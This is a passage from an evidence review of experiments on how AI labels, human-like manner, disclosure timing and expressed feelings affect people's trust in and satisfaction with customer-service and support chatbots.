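Viewers found Ro much more credible when the replies were both fast and responsive, and the label made no significant difference. This combination is a kind of mismatch, because people in the pilot associated attentive replies with humans and fast ones with chatbots. Viewers apparently wanted both qualities and didn't mind the mismatch.

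Lew and Walther favour social scripts over expectancy violations as an explanation because good service earned the same credibility under either label. A customer who asks about a shoe size wants a prompt answer, whether it comes from a person or a machine. But scripts do not explain the result for social attractiveness, which includes whether Ro would be pleasant company or could be a friend. The human label raised this rating by about three-quarters of a point, regardless of how Ro behaved. Lew and Walther suggest that people judge a chatbot's usefulness by its behaviour, but also consider whether it is human or a machine when judging it as a possible friend.

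An experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues also suggests that a label can change how people relate to a chatbot without changing their trust. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that 22 people talked to the same chatbot twice, with it introduced once as a human research assistant called Sam and once as "Chatbot D12". They wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, but did not rate Sam as significantly more trustworthy. Most suspected that both were chatbots, so the label had an effect even on people who doubted it. However, the sample is very small, and the human name may have mattered as much as the claim to be human.

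The shoe shop experiment is not enough to reject expectancy violations theory. Lew and Walther measured expectations only in the pilot, so they can't be sure that viewers in the main experiment were surprised. Viewers were also watching someone else's chat, which ended in mild disappointment because the customer bought nothing. To exceed expectations, a chatbot might need to solve the customer's problem as well as listen.

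The sample was also a little small. Lew and Walther argue that it was large enough because they detected an interaction between speed and responsiveness, but this shows only that they could detect an interaction of that size. With 258 people, they had at least an 80% chance of detecting an interaction between label and behaviour only if its partial eta squared was about 0.03 or more. The label might also have a modest effect on trustworthiness by itself. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.1 points in favour of the chatbot label to 0.5 points in favour of the human label.

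Lew and Walther recruited 485 people, and 115 of them misremembered whether Ro was a human or a chatbot or said they couldn't recall. Real customers may overlook labels just as often. The researchers excluded the 115 people from the analysis, which is a common precaution but could have hidden a real effect. If an attentive chatbot led some viewers to remember it as human, the analysis left out the people whose expectations the chatbot had exceeded most.

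### Expectations since language models

Lew and Walther published these results in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Their pilot participants mostly expected scripted replies from a chatbot. Someone who now uses a language model every day probably expects it to answer the exact question and remember how the conversation began. Lew and Walther foresaw that people might come to expect more responsive AI.

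If people now expect more from chatbots, an attentive one would no longer surprise them, and a scripted one would disappoint them. The human label may also no longer raise the responsiveness people expect, since some customers might now expect a program to read a long message more carefully than a busy employee would. Expectations could also depend on who runs the chatbot, since a person can be impressed by a general assistant and still expect very little from their electricity company's help page. Repeating the pilot would be a cheap way to find out.

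The social disadvantage of being a machine may last longer, because in the shoe shop experiment it did not depend on how the chatbot behaved. In *CompanionSim* (2026), American participants rated companion chatbots as less likeable, and had less cognitive trust in them, when the chatbots described themselves as AI or gave disclaimers about being AI. Frequent AI users gave higher ratings on both measures. Familiarity could make people more comfortable with chatbots, or people who already trust chatbots could use them more.

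### The cost of an AI label

The largest effect of a label comes from a field experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it was as effective as proficient workers and four times as effective as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, the purchase rate fell by 79.7%.

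Once customers knew they were talking to a chatbot, they were curt with it and their calls were much shorter. They also thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though the calls were highly structured and the chatbot could sell when it was unlabelled. In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), Luo attributes the result to a long-standing wariness of robots and mentions the *Terminator* films. Another reason may also be that few people want a sales call, and it is easier to hang up on a program than on a person.

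Customers in Luo and colleagues' experiment may have been reacting to a mismatch. The chatbot evidently sounded human enough to sell as well as a good employee, so an AI label would have clashed with its manner. But the experiment did not include a labelled chatbot that sounded like a machine, so it can't show whether customers disliked the clash or would have refused to buy from any chatbot.

Labelling the chatbot did much less harm when people had chosen to use the service. In *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025) built a working chatbot for a fictional fast-food delivery service. In their first experiment, 160 people ordered a pizza from it. For about half of them, the greeting included the words "I am a chatbot". These participants trusted the company less (4.81 out of 7, against 5.26 without the label) and had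 a less favourable attitude to it (4.35 against 5.35), but they were about as willing to buy from it as the others.

People placed the order mostly by pressing buttons, so many had probably guessed they were dealing with a program. The researchers say that the label lowered trust even if it only reminded people of what they already knew. However, the company was fictional and almost everyone realised this, so it is unclear how much they had thought about whether to trust it.

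### Does a sociable manner help?

De Cicco and colleagues varied both the chatbot's manner and its label in a second experiment with 231 people. The sociable version used emojis, animated images and informal language, and addressed users by name. If people want a chatbot's manner to match its label, an AI label should have hurt this version more than the plain one.

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) tested a similar combination in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, a field experiment with a Chinese freight platform whose chatbot phones truck drivers to offer them loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of the call. Some versions began with the chatbot introducing itself as "an AI customer service". Some added human-like hesitations and exclamations, such as "that, uh…" before naming a city, or "Super!" when the driver was interested.

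The table compares the two experiments. The figures for the drivers are estimates from a statistical model in Xu and colleagues' online appendix. The human-like version is the one with both hesitations and exclamations.

| | No AI label, plain manner | No AI label, human-like manner | AI label, plain manner | AI label, human-like manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Cicco and colleagues, trust in the company (out of 7) | 5.35 | 5.03 | 4.23 | 5.23 |
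| Xu and colleagues, drivers who responded | 85% | 92% | 74% | 87% |

In both experiments, a human-like manner reduced the negative effect of the AI label. The label lowered trust in the pizza company by 1.12 points when the chatbot was plain (d of about 0.9), but had no significant effect when the chatbot was sociable. Among the drivers, the label lowered the response rate by 11 percentage points when the speech was plain. Labelled calls with human-like speech had a slightly higher response rate than unlabelled calls with plain speech, but the difference was not significant.

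Combining an AI label with a human-like manner did no visible harm. In each experiment, the worst version was the one whose label and manner both suggested a machine. In the pizza experiment, participants trusted the other three versions about equally. This is consistent with compensation, because a sociable manner raised trust only when the label had lowered it.

The drivers' results look more like separate effects that add up. Human-like speech roughly doubled the odds of a response (the number of drivers who responded for each one who didn't), both with and without the AI label. The response rate rose more with the label (13 points) than without it (7 points), but there was less room for improvement without the label, where 85% of drivers already responded. The label and the manner of speaking apparently acted independently, and a mismatch between them did not reduce responses any further.

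The AI label also had little effect on whether drivers seemed willing to take the load. With plain speech, the label made little difference, and human-like speech raised willingness by 13 points without the label and 14 with it. So the drivers who dropped out because of the label may have been ones who would have turned down the offer anyway. Luo and colleagues' customers had much less reason to listen than a driver with an empty truck, who may want the call.

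It is less clear why human-like speech helped. Xu and colleagues suggest that it increased trust, and they found that drivers revealed more information to the human-like chatbot. But human-like speech may also have made the label less convincing. In the sample calls, the chatbot says that it is an AI and, a moment later, "I am the dispatcher", hesitating as a person would. A driver who half-heard the introduction could easily conclude that a person was calling. If so, human-like speech worked partly by undermining the disclosure, which matters wherever the law requires one.

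The pizza experiment is less open to this objection, because De Cicco and colleagues kept only participants who passed a check on whether they had noticed a disclosure. But its participants were mostly in their early twenties and were ordering fast food. Animated images might not reassure a bank's customers. The sociable style also did not raise trust in an unlabelled chatbot. Trust was 0.32 points lower than with the plain style, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

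Neither experiment included a chatbot that claimed to be human, and people may have guessed that an unlabeled chatbot was a machine. These results are therefore about adding an honest label to a chatbot, and are weaker evidence about what happens when a supposed human behaves like a machine.

### Learning the truth later

The Institute for Public Relations' *Consumer perceived humanness of online organizational agents* summarises two studies of live chats on company websites, with 172 and 375 participants. More than a third of participants mistook a program for a person or a person for a program. Participants trusted an agent less when they thought it was a machine, but this doesn't prove that the belief caused the distrust. People may assume that an unhelpful reply came from a machine.

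Luo and colleagues also tested what happens when customers learn only later that a supposed human was a chatbot. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* describes chatbots that identified themselves after the conversation or only after the customer had decided whether to buy. Late disclosure reduced the damage to sales. Disclosure after the decision couldn't have changed it. Disclosure between the conversation and the decision is a better test, since customers could still have refused.

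De Cicco and colleagues found that people trusted a company more when they learned they were dealing with a chatbot before the chat rather than during it. In their third experiment, 214 people ordered from the same delivery service. Some read on a separate page before the chat that they would be talking to a chatbot. Others learned it only from the chatbot's own messages, including "I am a programmed textbot" and a closing line that thanked them for ordering with "the chatbot Pizzabot". Trust in the company averaged 5.25 with the advance notice, practically the same as with no disclosure (5.26), but only 3.82 when the disclosure came during the chat.

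These results conflict less than they seem. A person who answers a sales call can hang up on learning that the caller is a chatbot, and late disclosure takes away the chance to do so early. The pizza customers had already agreed to place an order, so the advance notice gave them little reason to leave and may have prepared them for the rest of the chat. The two studies also measured different things, and a customer can buy something and still think less of the company.

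The pizza versions differed in wording and repetition as well as timing. People with the advance notice read one neutral sentence, while the others saw repeated reminders, and "I am a programmed textbot" is an odd, mechanical thing for a chatbot to write. Some of the 1.4-point drop may therefore be due to these other differences. Lew and Walther describe an experiment by Groom and colleagues that does support telling people early. Participants rated artificial agents more favourably when the researchers had set expectations at the start and the agents met them, but setting expectations did not affect their ratings of humans.

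De Cicco and colleagues attribute the loss of trust to "speciesism", which they use to mean the belief that humans are superior to non-human agents, whatever those agents can do. They measured it with nine statements and split participants at the median score. Disclosure significantly lowered trust only in the higher-scoring half.

This fits the idea that prejudice causes the distrust, but the scale includes statements such as "I prefer interacting with humans rather than non-human agents". Someone could agree with that after years of bad customer service without believing that humans are superior. Participants also seem to have rated these statements after the chat, as in the first experiment, so an irritating chatbot could have raised their scores. The result shows that people who dislike chatbots trust a company less when its chatbot keeps reminding them what it is, but it doesn't establish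 why they dislike chatbots.

Even the pizza experiment didn't test the discovery of a lie, because its chatbot had never claimed to be human. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), the researchers measured trust before telling participants that one of their chat partners had been an AI. The damage from a false claim to be human could outlast the conversation, and sales figures from a single call would not show it. For example, customers might buy from a hidden chatbot that day but no longer answer the company's calls a month later.

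## Do human-like cues make a chatbot's failures more costly?

A chatbot's name, face and wording can all match and still lead customers to expect more help than it can give. If customers resent this, the same failure should do more harm to a human-like chatbot than to a plain one. But people may instead be more forgiving of something that seems like a person. *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which people lost less trust in human-like computer agents than in ordinary computer systems after a failure.

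### Angry customers

*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) first analyzes a mobile phone company's records of 461,689 chatbot sessions, including 34,639 that customers had rated. The chatbot had a name, a cartoon avatar of a young woman and a profile page listing likes and dislikes. Every customer used the same chatbot, so the researchers could not compare it with a less human-like one. Instead, they counted how often customers used its name, as a sign that they were treating it like a person, and measured anger by the share of angry words in their messages.

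Customers who used the chatbot's name tended to give lower ratings if they also used angry words, but not otherwise. This interaction was only just significant (p = 0.05), and there are other possible explanations. A customer might type the name sarcastically, or because the chatbot has repeatedly misunderstood them. The researchers adjusted for the software's confidence score, but that score can be high even when the software has misinterpreted a message.

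They then ran four experiments, with final samples of 171 to 365 people. Participants imagined a problem with buying a camera and chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a human-like avatar and called itself "I". In the angry version of the story, they had already waited on hold while customer service passed them from one representative to another. The chatbot asked questions, mostly through drop-down menus, and usually ended by saying that a representative would contact them. The table shows the averages for participants who read the angry version.

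| Measure | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Opinion of the company (out of 7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Intention to buy (out of 7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Opinion of the company, no warning (out of 7) | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Opinion of the company, after a warning to expect little (out of 7) | 4.25 | 4.32 |

Without a warning, angry participants responded worse to Jamie in all four experiments. The published statistics imply a small to medium effect each time (d of roughly 0.3 to 0.5).

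Participants who read the neutral story did not respond significantly worse to Jamie, the human-like chatbot, than to the plain one. In a further experiment, people who read a sad story were more satisfied with Jamie than with the plain chatbot (2.53 against 1.90). Whether a human-like chatbot that gives poor service gets lower ratings than a plain one therefore depends on the customer's mood.

### Inflated expectations

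Crolic and colleagues think that a name and a face raise people's expectations of a chatbot, and that angry people punish the company when the chatbot disappoints them. In one experiment, participants expected more from Jamie, the chatbot with human-like cues, than from a plain chatbot before the chat (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7). Afterwards, they rated what the two had done for them about equally (3.88 for Jamie and 4.09 for the plain chatbot).

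If disappointment causes the penalty, the penalty should disappear when the chatbot solves the problem. In another experiment, some participants got a clear answer about the camera and a delivery date in time for their event. They thought equally well of the company whichever chatbot they had used. However, the test of whether solving the problem changed the effect of human-likeness fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

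The statistical evidence that expectations caused the penalty is weaker. Angry participants' intention to buy fell by 0.84 points, but Crolic and colleagues estimated that only 0.07 points of this drop came through their expectations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The effect through expectations also did not differ significantly between angry and neutral participants. Neutral participants had been disappointed too, so something about anger must explain why only angry ones penalised the company. The researchers suggest that angry people are quicker to blame and retaliate.

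The final experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed expectations directly. They told some participants that the chatbot would do its best but that some situations were too complex for a bot, so "please don't get your hopes too high". These participants expected equally little from both chatbots, and the difference in their opinions of the company disappeared.

The warning didn't improve opinions overall, though. The company's rating rose by 0.42 points with Jamie and fell by 0.38 with the plain chatbot, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The company was rated highest when customers used the plain chatbot without a warning. A company that expects angry customers could therefore do at least as well by leaving out the name and face as by keeping them and adding a warning.

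### A breakdown at the bank

Law and colleagues measured trust, which none of these experiments did, in a study of 251 people who used a fictional bank's chatbot. The human-like version was called Robin, had a human-looking avatar and said things like "I am happy to help you". The machine-like version introduced itself as an automated agent and used brief, impersonal wording. Participants asked about interest rates, then asked how to apply for a loan, then requested an appointment with an adviser.

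For some participants, the chatbot failed to understand the question about applying for a loan. It then either answered after they rephrased the question or never answered it. The table shows average trust out of 7.

| | No breakdown | Answered after rephrasing | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like, trust on the loan question | 5.64 | 4.88 | 1.40 |
| Machine-like, trust on the loan question | 4.77 | 4.55 | 1.33 |
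| Human-like, overall trust | 5.32 | 4.84 | 3.46 |
| Machine-like, overall trust | 4.72 | 4.59 | 3.29 |

Performance affected overall trust far more than human-likeness did (partial eta squared of 0.23 versus 0.018), and the two did not interact significantly. Human-like cues did not protect the chatbot when it failed, or clearly make the failure worse.

On the loan question, trust in the human-like chatbot fell by 4.24 points after an unrepaired breakdown, while trust in the machine-like one fell by 3.44. But the human-like chatbot's name and manner had given it a small advantage in trust, which the breakdown removed. Both ended near the bottom of the scale, and the human-like chatbot was no less trusted than the machine-like one.

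A modest extra penalty for human-like cues is still possible. The human-like chatbot lost 0.43 points more overall trust than the machine-like one, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, estimated from the published figures. An experiment of this size cannot distinguish a substantial extra loss from none.

The breakdown also made the chatbot seem less human. Robin scored 4.35 out of 7 for human-likeness when it worked perfectly and 2.92 when it never answered the loan question, slightly below the machine-like chatbot that worked perfectly (3.18). Understanding a question is apparently a human-like cue in itself, and it can matter more than a face and a name. This complicates the idea that people hold a failing chatbot to a human standard, because they may no longer see it as very human-like by the time they judge it.

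The bank results are compatible with those of Crolic and colleagues. Nobody had given the bank's customers a reason to be angry, and Crolic and colleagues' participants did not penalise Jamie when they were in a neutral mood. The two studies also measured different things. In the experiment with the warning, where everyone had read the angry story, participants did not rate Jamie's performance significantly lower than the plain chatbot's, even when they thought less of the company. Angry customers may punish a company for its human-like chatbot without thinking the chatbot is any less competent.

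The failure at the bank also did fairly limited damage to trust. When the chatbot successfully booked the appointment a minute or so later, participants trusted it on that task about as much as if nothing had gone wrong, though their overall trust in it remained lower.

### Repairing trust

Human-like cues might also help a chatbot respond to its own mistakes. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025), 512 people in China saw a conversation in which an AI doctor gave advice about fish oil that conflicted with what they already knew. Average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7. After the AI doctor explained the error and offered either sympathy or more information, trust recovered only to 3.88.

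Trust recovered slightly more when the conversation included an image of a human-like doctor than when it appeared in a standard ChatGPT window (4.03 against 3.72). The researchers added the image only after measuring how much the error had damaged trust, so this result shows its effect on repair, not whether it made the error more damaging. The benefit came almost entirely from combining the image with sympathy, which scored 4.26, while the other three combinations scored between 3.72 and 3.81. Sympathy neither raised nor lowered trust in the plain window, so the human-like cues helped only when combined.

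It is less clear whom the chatbot should blame. In the plain window, trust was lower when the AI doctor blamed the user for giving too little information (3.49) than when it blamed itself (3.96). With the human-like doctor, whom it blamed made no real difference. *Who's Sorry Now*, a 2025 paper on chatbot apologies, reports that Kim and Song found nearly the opposite. In their work, human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, and machine-like agents by blaming circumstances. The results may differ partly because blaming circumstances is more polite than blaming a patient. But the evidence does not yet support a rule about which excuse suits which kind of chatbot.

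The clearest crossover in the text-chatbot experiments comes from *The Effects of Chatbot Recovery Strategies and Anthropomorphic Image Type* (Wang, Xu and Wu, 2026). In this study, 162 Chinese students read about a chatbot that hit an unknown error while booking a flight and succeeded on the second attempt. Its avatar was either warm, with a broad smile and casual clothes, or competent, with a slight smile and formal clothes. After the error, the chatbot offered either sympathy or an explanation with possible solutions. The table shows average satisfaction out of 7.

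| | Sympathy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Warm avatar | 6.10 | 4.86 |
| Competent avatar | 4.37 | 6.48 |

Students were more satisfied with both matched versions than with either mismatched one, by an average of 1.67 points. This effect of consistency is far larger than in the other text experiments, and the procedure may have exaggerated it. Before rating their satisfaction, students answered questions about whether the avatar was warm or competent and whether the response was emotional or informative, which could have made them notice the match or mismatch. Both avatars were human-like, so the result is about consistent personality, as in the early experiments with stick figures. It is not evidence that a robot avatar should avoid expressing sympathy.

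In one experiment, a chatbot's friendly manner made its failures seem less serious but did not change what people did. For *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) had 132 students in Shanghai decide how many of 100 virtual coins to invest on a chatbot's advice in each of seven rounds. The chatbot, Tobi, had a robotic avatar and spoke either as a friend or as a servant who called the student "master". The researchers arranged for the investments in rounds four and six to lose money.

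After the first loss, students' trust ratings fell by 1.53 points out of 10 for the friend and 2.58 for the servant. Neither the change in investment nor the later recovery differed significantly between the two. The friend's main advantage came in the first round, before any loss, when students gave it 76 coins, compared with 66 for the servant. Mou and colleagues' tests of recovery do not support their claim that friendship helps trust recover.

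Correcting the error may matter more than the chatbot's manner. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot that corrected its own factual error changed people's beliefs as effectively as a correction from an outside source, but only self-correction left the chatbot's credibility intact. A stronger social connection with the chatbot made its corrections more effective. Research on robots reviewed in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) suggests that combining an explanation with an apology is among the best ways to restore trust, while a promise to do better can backfire if the robot fails again.

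### Do modest cues help?

If people penalise a chatbot for falling short of its cues, designers might try to gain trust by making it look less capable than it is. Rheu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*, tested this idea with a chatbot that offered emotional support. They labelled it an expert or a non-expert and gave it either generic replies or ones that responded to what the person had said.

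Generic replies led people to rate the expert worse than the non-expert and to feel less emotionally validated. Responsive replies helped under either label. This fits the version of expectancy violations theory in which only bad surprises affect evaluations. Lew and Walther's shoe shop experiment is also consistent with that version. People expected less of the chatbot than of the human, but they rated an attentive chatbot no more credible than an equally attentive human.

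The best evidence for a gain from presenting an agent as less competent comes from Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. They had 260 people plan a trip with what they thought was an AI agent, while a person secretly typed its replies. Beforehand, participants read a metaphor for the agent, such as a toddler or a shrewd executive. The operators didn't know which metaphor each participant had seen. When the metaphor suggested low competence, participants rated the agent as more usable and were more willing to use it again and cooperate with it.

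This could be a reward for exceeding low expectations, but it could equally be a penalty for disappointing high ones, and comparing modest with impressive metaphors cannot show how much each contributes. Participants thought the operators were less competent than the high-competence metaphors had implied, even though the operators were human. In Crolic and colleagues' experiment, people who had read the warning found that the chatbots slightly exceeded their expectations, yet they rated the company no higher overall than people who had not read it.

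In another study, Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more interested in trying an agent when its metaphor suggested high competence. A company that calls its chatbot a toddler may therefore please the customers who use it but discourage others from trying it.

Warmth had the opposite effect to competence. People rated agents with warmer metaphors more favourably, talked to them for longer and were more willing to cooperate with them. A toddler and an executive are equally human, so these results suggest that the risk comes more from implying competence the chatbot lacks than from seeming human. Preliminary results in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) fit this. Making a customer-service chatbot sensitive to emotion raised people's trust in it and their belief in its competence, but about a third of participants in each group still said that their issue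 was unresolved. A warm manner can therefore raise trust without improving the service, which benefits the company but may lead customers to rely on the chatbot more than its performance justifies.

The evidence that chatbots are penalized for falling short of their cues is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are rewarded for exceeding them, but the penalty doesn't always appear. It appeared when customers were angry or the label implied expertise, while Law and colleagues found no clear sign of it for trust in an ordinary banking task. A chatbot that performs better than a modest cue suggests seems to gain little beyond the usual benefit of good service.

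## Do people object when a machine speaks as if it had feelings?

When people ordered pizza or took a call about freight, a sociable manner helped a chatbot that disclosed it was an AI. Emojis and hesitations are only a way of talking, but a chatbot that says "I am delighted to help" claims to have a feeling, and most people doubt that a program has any. Taken literally, that claim contradicts the chatbot's statement that it is a machine.

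### Cheerful customer service

Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang ran three experiments on messages that express feelings for *Bots with Feelings*. In the first, 155 students contacted customer service about an item missing from an order. The agent introduced itself as either a person or a chatbot, and its messages were either neutral or cheerful. The cheerful agent wrote that it was "delighted" to handle the request, while the neutral one wrote only that it was handling it.

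Mitchell (2023), who reported the results for the *Wall Street Journal*, gives average satisfaction with the human agent as 5.86 out of 7 with neutral wording and 6.57 with cheerful wording. With the chatbot, the wording made no significant difference. If students had disliked the contradiction itself, they should have been less satisfied with the cheerful chatbot than with the neutral one, and the results don't clearly show that.

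The researchers think two reactions cancelled each other out. In Delve's *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don’t Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service*, Han explains that people catch a good mood from a chatbot much as they do from a person. But they also expect machines to have no emotions, and they dislike it when a chatbot violates that expectation.

In the second experiment, 88 people asked a chatbot about returning a textbook. The researchers distinguished "communal" customers, who like friendly, personal service, from "exchange" customers, who just want to get the job done. The table shows average ratings out of 7.

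| | Neutral chatbot | Cheerful chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Communal customers, service quality | 5.22 | 6.11 |
| Communal customers, satisfaction | 5.46 | 6.35 |
| Exchange customers, service quality | 6.43 | 5.86 |
| Exchange customers, satisfaction | 6.71 | 6.28 |

Both kinds of customer knew they were talking to a machine, but only the exchange customers rated the cheerful version lower. They may have been the only ones who minded a machine claiming to be delighted, or they may dislike exclamation marks from anyone. The researchers could have checked this by including a human agent in this experiment too. According to Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), participants also described their orientation after the chat, so the chatbot could have influenced their answers.

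People may sometimes object because a chatbot's cheerfulness clashes with their own mood. *AI-chatbots’ positive emotional expression may backfire* (2026) reports that customers in a less positive mood were most satisfied with a moderately cheerful chatbot, while other customers were more satisfied the more cheerful it was. Both groups were dealing with a machine, so a general objection to machines expressing feelings doesn't explain the difference.

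### Understanding, sympathy and offers of help

Empathy matters more to a frightened patient than cheerfulness does to someone returning a textbook. Seitz (2024), in *Social Actor or Technology?*, asked 355 people to imagine having chest pain that spread to their arms and to describe it to a healthcare chatbot. After asking some questions, the chatbot told them the cause was most likely muscle tension and that a heart attack was unlikely.

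Three versions of the chatbot each expressed a different kind of empathy, three or four times per conversation. One claimed to understand how the user felt ("I can well understand your concerns"), one offered sympathy ("I feel sorry for you") and one promised help ("I will give my best to help you"). A fourth version expressed no empathy. In a second study, 345 people used the same chatbots, which were now named Jan and had a photo of a doctor. In a third, 361 people watched a video of a nearly identical text conversation with a human physician.

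The table shows how warm and authentic each version seemed, out of 7. The authenticity score is based on whether the agent seemed to fake its identity or put on its behaviour to please users, so it is close to a direct measure of the mismatch.

| | Chatbot, warmth | Chatbot, authenticity | "Jan", warmth | "Jan", authenticity | Physician, warmth | Physician, authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
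| No empathy | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 | 4.97 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Understanding | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 4.19 | 5.59 | 5.20 |
| Sympathy | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.22 | 5.71 | 4.96 |
| Promise of help | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.54 | 5.02 |

Every kind of empathy made both chatbots and the physician seem warmer. Claims to understand or sympathise also made the chatbots seem 0.75 to 1 point less authentic, but had no significant effect on how authentic the physician seemed. A promise of help, which a program can keep without feeling anything, lowered the chatbots' authenticity less, and the effect was not significant for Jan.

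The comparison with the physician is weaker than the comparisons between chatbots, because Seitz didn't randomly assign people to a human or a machine. The third study also used a video instead of a live chat. Still, people seem to notice when a machine claims a feeling, and a human picture doesn't make the claim more believable. Jan's name and photo made the chatbot seem a little warmer but less authentic overall (4.54, against 4.82 without them), and didn't significantly change how empathy affected authenticity.

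Empathy had no significant overall effect on trust in any of the three studies. Seitz's explanation is that warmth raises trust while inauthenticity lowers it. In the first study, claiming to understand raised warmth by 0.68 points and lowered authenticity by 1.02. Each extra point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust, and each point of authenticity with 0.28, so the two effects nearly cancel:

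$$0.68\times0.36-1.02\times0.28\approx-0.04$$

The physician's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Empathy made the physician seem warmer and no less authentic, so nothing offset the gain, yet trust still didn't rise significantly. The study may have been too small to detect a gain in trust of about a quarter of a point, or warmth may do little for trust in someone diagnosing chest pain. The link between warmth and trust is also only a correlation, and people who like an agent tend to rate it highly on everything.

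In the eye-tracking experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, empathic replies raised trust in a medical chatbot regardless of its avatar, perhaps because each student saw replies with and without empathy and could compare them.

### The same message under two labels

Other researchers keep an empathic message the same and change only who people think wrote it. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) separated a message's actual source from its supposed source. According to its abstract, AI was better at detecting emotions, and its messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did. But recipients felt less heard when they realised that a message came from an AI.

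*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises the same research and adds that people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were correctly labelled. The AI's better wording apparently offset the negative effect of its label.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of label experiments, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received a reply written by a language model. The researchers told them that either an AI or another person had written it. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them.

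Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reports that the first of these studies found an effect on empathy ratings of d = 0.34. This means that a randomly chosen reader of a "human" reply would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of an "AI" reply about 60% of the time. Zhao repeated the study for a university class, with a newer model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and a final sample of 272 people, and found a slightly larger effect (d = 0.47). Average ratings were 9.15 out of 10 for "human" replies and 8.46 for "AI" replies.

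Participants rated the AI-labeled reply as very empathic (8.46 on average), though less so than when it was labeled as written by a person, so there is little sign that they objected to empathy from a machine. The label had a similar effect on a broader measure that included a mutual sense of trust and respect (d = 0.43 in the original study and 0.37 in Zhao's). Neither study tested whether participants would rely on the AI.

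The kind of empathy also mattered. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to show that it understood the person's emotions, to share them, or to express concern and support. The label made almost no difference to ratings of replies that showed understanding, but it lowered ratings of the other two kinds. Zhao found a similar pattern when participants rated these three aspects of a single reply. People seem willing to believe that an AI understands why they are upset, but less willing to believe that it shares their feelings or cares about them.

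### A perceived mismatch or a lower value?

Lower ratings when a message is labeled as AI-generated don't prove that people see a contradiction between the label and the message. People may mark down anything an AI produces, or they may find nothing wrong with the message but value empathy less when it comes from a machine.

Telling these explanations apart requires messages that make no claim to feelings, under both labels. The invented averages below show why.

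| What people do | Human, claims feelings | Human, no such claim | AI, claims feelings | AI, no such claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark down anything from an AI | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Give an AI no credit for feelings | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Object when an AI claims feelings | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

An experiment that uses only emotional messages compares the first and third columns, where the AI label lowers the rating in every row. Comparing the last two columns tests whether people object to the mismatch. If they do, an AI should be rated lower when it claims feelings than when it doesn't.

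Han, Yin and Zhang's first experiment had all four of these conditions, and its results look most like the middle row. Cheerfulness improved people's evaluations of a person but not of a chatbot. Seitz's participants did object in their ratings of authenticity, but not in their ratings of trust.

There is also evidence that people rate AI advice lower in general, not only on qualities that involve feelings. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that an AI label made medical advice seem less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28), although reliability has nothing to do with having feelings. Ratings were just as low when the label credited a human and an AI together, even though the human could presumably feel concern for a patient.

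*The illusion of empathy* describes an experiment in which people rated how authentic a message was before and after learning who had sent it. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when the sender was an AI, and from 3.80 to 2.15 when it was an unknown person. When the sender was a friend, it rose from 3.83 to 4.35. Strangers have feelings too, so machines' lack of emotions can't fully explain the fall. People may doubt warm words from anyone who has no reason to care about them, in which case the mismatch is between the message and the relationship. Each group had only about 40 people.

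People's choices also suggest that they value human attention for its own sake. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants preferred to wait for a human rather than get an immediate reply from an AI, and a few waited just to have a person read what they had written, even though that person would not reply. Those few can't have been avoiding an AI's false claims, because they weren't going to get a message from the human either. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same preference in its title.

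Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* offers the explanation that a chatbot, unlike a friend, gives up no time or energy to listen to a long account of a breakup. This could also explain why Rubin and colleagues' participants found "human" replies less empathic if they suspected that AI had helped write them. Someone who gets help with the wording may still mean every word, but has made less effort. Zhao didn't find a significant effect of this suspicion, though Zhao's sample was much smaller.

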